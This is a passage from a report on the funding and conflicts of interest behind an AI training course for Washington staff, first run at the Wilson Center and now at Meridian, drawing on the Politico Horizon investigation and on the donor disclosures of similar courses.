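The Tech Labs resumed that autumn at the Meridian International Center, a diplomacy nonprofit in Washington. Meridian held a reception on October 14, 2025, to welcome the program, together with SeedAI, a nonprofit that had partnered with the Wilson Center on the AI Primer series for Congress. Kellee Wicker, who had led STIP at the Wilson Center, now ran the labs as vice president of Meridian's Center for Technology, Innovation & Space. The labs kept their six-week format.

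The course apparently kept its audience in the agencies after losing the official standing of its old host. The guests identified in Meridian's photographs of the reception came from the FBI, the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and three other executive branch bodies. None were from a congressional office.

Meridian has since widened the program, and its 2026 offerings include a cybersecurity lab and a pilot "Diplomatic AI Lab," a two-day version of the course for diplomats whose work involves AI governance. Unlike the Wilson Center's introductory course, the pilot has AI safety among its listed main subjects. The shorter format gives participants less time to get to know one another, a large part of what Ryan and Allison had praised.

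It is not clear who pays for the course now. Meridian thanks no funder in its account of the relaunch. Teresa Carlson, who gave the opening toast with Wicker, is a Meridian trustee and president of the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Meridian does not say that she or the firm contributed money, or that SeedAI's part in the partnership is financial.

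## The dispute over private funding of staff training

The sponsor of a course like this one may influence what congressional staff learn. Open Philanthropy believed that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, had ties to two leading AI companies, and paid to teach people who help write AI law. An aide can discount what a lobbyist says because the lobbyist has a known client and a request. A sponsor's interests are harder to see in a free course at a nonpartisan institute, but the course's topics and teachers may still affect which problems the aide thinks Congress should solve. Few congressional offices have the technical expertise to notice a slant.

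### The Politico investigation

The fullest public version of this objection concerns a different program. In the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It did so through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon described as in effect created by Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The article is mainly about these fellows and does not name the Wilson Center, although the five grants for the Center's course totaled more than the funding for that first group.

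Two of the critics Bordelon quoted raised ethical concerns. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

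Two AI researchers worried more about the subject matter. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, thought a focus on threats to human survival would steer lawmakers away from the harms of existing systems, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, added that Congress has a short attention span for technology and might act on AI only once, in which case time spent on speculative risks would leave less for present ones.

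Raji also saw a commercial danger in some senators' proposal to require companies to get a license before working on advanced AI. She expected that only a few firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would be able to comply. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those wealthy companies and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems.

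How much licensing would burden start-ups depends largely on which developers need a license. Suppose that complying costs $5 million a year. If every developer needs a license, a start-up with a $10 million budget spends half of it on compliance, while a company with a $1 billion budget spends 0.5%. If only models that cost more than $100 million to train need one, the start-up pays nothing until it tries to compete with the leaders. Anthropic's position also complicates the charge. Its co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners."

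Levine rejected the idea that financial interests motivated the funder or its grantees. He said that Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, or direct fellows to particular offices.

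The denial about screening is only partly convincing. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic ..." though it also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot also did not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. He was more persuasive about the need for such programs. Ideally, he said, government offices would have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and would not need fellowships like Horizon's.

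### A seminar compared with a fellowship

Stretton's complaint about drafting bills does not apply to the Wilson Center course. A Horizon fellow works in a congressional office on a salary from the funder and may help write legislation. A Wilson Center student already had a government job, attended 12 hours of classes, and returned to the same supervisor. The Center's published admission criteria concerned seniority, experience and interest, and did not mention views on AI risk.

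His complaint about educating lawmakers fits the grants better, because their purpose was education. A class of up to 25 people could also reach many more offices than a single fellow. And informing staff can turn into advocacy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, circulated a detailed proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 Hill staffers from both parties. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, but told Bordelon that the money had no bearing on its recommendations. No source suggests that the Wilson Center's teachers promoted such a proposal, but the sessions were off the record, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

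The objection is stronger when applied to everything Open Philanthropy funded. It gave $97 million in two grants to CSET, the Georgetown research center, about 27 times what it gave for the Wilson Center course. An aide could take the course, read a CSET report, hear a RAND researcher testify and work beside a Horizon fellow without realizing that the same funder had supported all four. Even if each were fair, the aide might overestimate how many independent experts agreed. But that would be a problem only if the four gave similar advice, and CSET said that some of its researchers emphasized present harms.

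### Whether the syllabus favored the funder's concerns

The published topics do not support the charge that the course neglected present harms. By 2024 bias had its own session, while no title in the introductory course mentioned catastrophic risk. But titles are weak evidence of what teachers said, since a session on national security could be about military drones or about systems that escape human control. According to the Wilson Center's *Annual Report 2023*, the program that ran the course also led an exercise with the White House science office and other partners in which 2,300 participants attacked 10 leading AI models to learn about their security and bias problems.

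Safety became more prominent later, in the advanced course and in the Meridian International Center's course for diplomats. The introductory course that the Wilson Center planned for summer 2025 had a session on "Computational Governance" and none with bias in the title. These changes came after Open Philanthropy's last known grant should have ended, so its money probably doesn't explain them.

Under the Wilson Center's *Statement of Principles on Private Gifts*, the funder had no formal authority over the content. The Center welcomes advice from donors but reserves the "exclusive right to determine all content and participants in programming." It refuses gifts that create a conflict of interest or restrict its programming priorities. It also says that it does not depend on any single source of private money. That claim applies to the whole institution, and one course could still rely heavily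 on one donor.

A funder can influence a course without choosing its teachers. Open Philanthropy decided that AI should be the subject, paid for a pilot, and then recommended a much larger grant. Organizers who hope for renewed funding have a reason to keep the funder's interests in mind, even if nobody asks them to. Open Philanthropy also said it hoped to empower influential experts, which gave it an interest in who taught or attended. Neither organization appears to have published a grant agreement or any correspondence about the syllabus, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy suggested speakers or topics.

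### What participants could learn about the funder

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both published the amounts and purposes of the Wilson Center grants. The January 2022 grant also appears in the Wilson Center's profile on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Two descriptions of the network's influence are therefore too strong for these grants. Venkatasubramanian told Bordelon that it was "all kind of hidden," and Sage Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the investigation in Fortune, called it covert.

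Applicants were much less likely to learn who funded the training. The Wilson Center (2020) did not name a funder when it announced the summer 2020 course, nearly two years after the first grant. Its 2024 course page did not name one either, though the last grant had probably run out by then. The Center may have told participants in class, but no source records this.

The Center's general disclosures were not much help either. Its policy was to update its public list of donors every quarter, but the Wilson Center's *Donors* page, as it stood in 2026, names no donors. It has only a description of the Center and contact details for its fundraising office. The 2023 annual report has three pages on partners and names the foundation that first funded the Center's refugee program. It leaves out Open Philanthropy, whose training grant should still have been running for most or all of that year.

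The Center therefore fell short of the standard that Skaggs proposed for fellows, at least in its recruitment material for staff. One sentence on the application page would have met that standard. An aide who knew that the funder was worried about an AI catastrophe could have taken that into account when judging the course, and might still have found the teaching fair.

### Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board

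Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated at least the first four Wilson Center grants, was one of Anthropic's four board members by October 2023. Levine told Bordelon that Muehlhauser "holds no financial interest" in the company. That answers a charge that he stood to profit personally, but directors have duties to a company even if they own no shares in it.

The dates reduce the importance of this conflict for the Wilson Center grants. Muehlhauser investigated the 2018 and 2020 grants before Anthropic began in 2021, so he could not have been on its board at the time. No source gives the date he joined. Anthropic later thanked him for helping it through its "first phase of growth," which suggests that he joined early. He may already have been a director when Open Philanthropy recommended the pilot grant in April 2021 or the large grant in January 2022. Open Philanthropy does not name an investigator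 for the January grant.

Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. The company said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. He explained that the seat conflicted with that work, including policy advocacy. He evidently took the conflict seriously even though he had no financial stake.

The tie to OpenAI is more relevant to the early grants. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which Levine described as support for safety work and not an investment. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He was therefore on the board when Open Philanthropy recommended the first three Wilson Center grants. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic hired him after he left Open Philanthropy's staff.

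Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor, had business links to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and has pledged to put any returns into philanthropy. These ties are good reasons for disclosure, but they do not show that anyone designed the course to help either company. Teaching congressional aides the basics of neural networks would also be an indirect way to do that.

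### Later criticism and the ethics rules

Later critics kept focusing on Horizon. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticizes the group from the right, citing its seed money from Open Philanthropy and its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. No criticism or defense published from 2024 to 2026 appears to specifically address the funding of the Wilson Center course or its successor at Meridian. Critics may have considered a seminar harmless or not known who paid for it.

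The House and Senate limit the gifts that staff may accept, but both make an exception for free training that is in the chamber's interest, including food served to everyone as part of it. The exception's wording does not require the organizer to name its donors or present several points of view. The rules are stricter for privately paid travel, such as a flight to California for a course. Staff need approval from their ethics committee before the trip and must disclose it publicly afterwards. Attending a free class in Washington generally leaves no public record.

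### How other courses present themselves

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is much more open about its viewpoint. In its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, it invites staff to study AI "through a market-oriented lens" and discuss the institute's own research. The course's themes include the benefits of competition and the danger of government "picking winners and losers." The 2026 course had the same format as the Wilson Center's, with six weekly two-hour off-the-record sessions. R Street says it designed the course to conform to House and Senate ethics rules, but does not say on the course page who pays for it.

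Stanford HAI is more open about the speakers at its boot camp. Its August 2026 booklet lists them by session, so staff could see that they would hear from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, and John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Raji also spoke, on a panel about AI governance. In their welcome note, the organizers argue that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research, a policy that would benefit Stanford. They thank speakers and staff but no donors.

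The Wilson Center course now has a host with closer links to industry. The Meridian International Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the venture capital firm General Catalyst among donors of $100,000 to $249,999. Meta gave between $50,000 and $99,999, and SeedAI, Meridian's partner for the relaunch of the labs, gave between $10,000 and $24,999. Open Philanthropy is not listed under its old or new name, though two donors are anonymous. The gifts are to Meridian as a whole, and it does not say whether any of the money supports the labs. If it does, the conflict of interest is more direct than with Open Philanthropy, because several of these companies sell the technology that the students may help to regulate.
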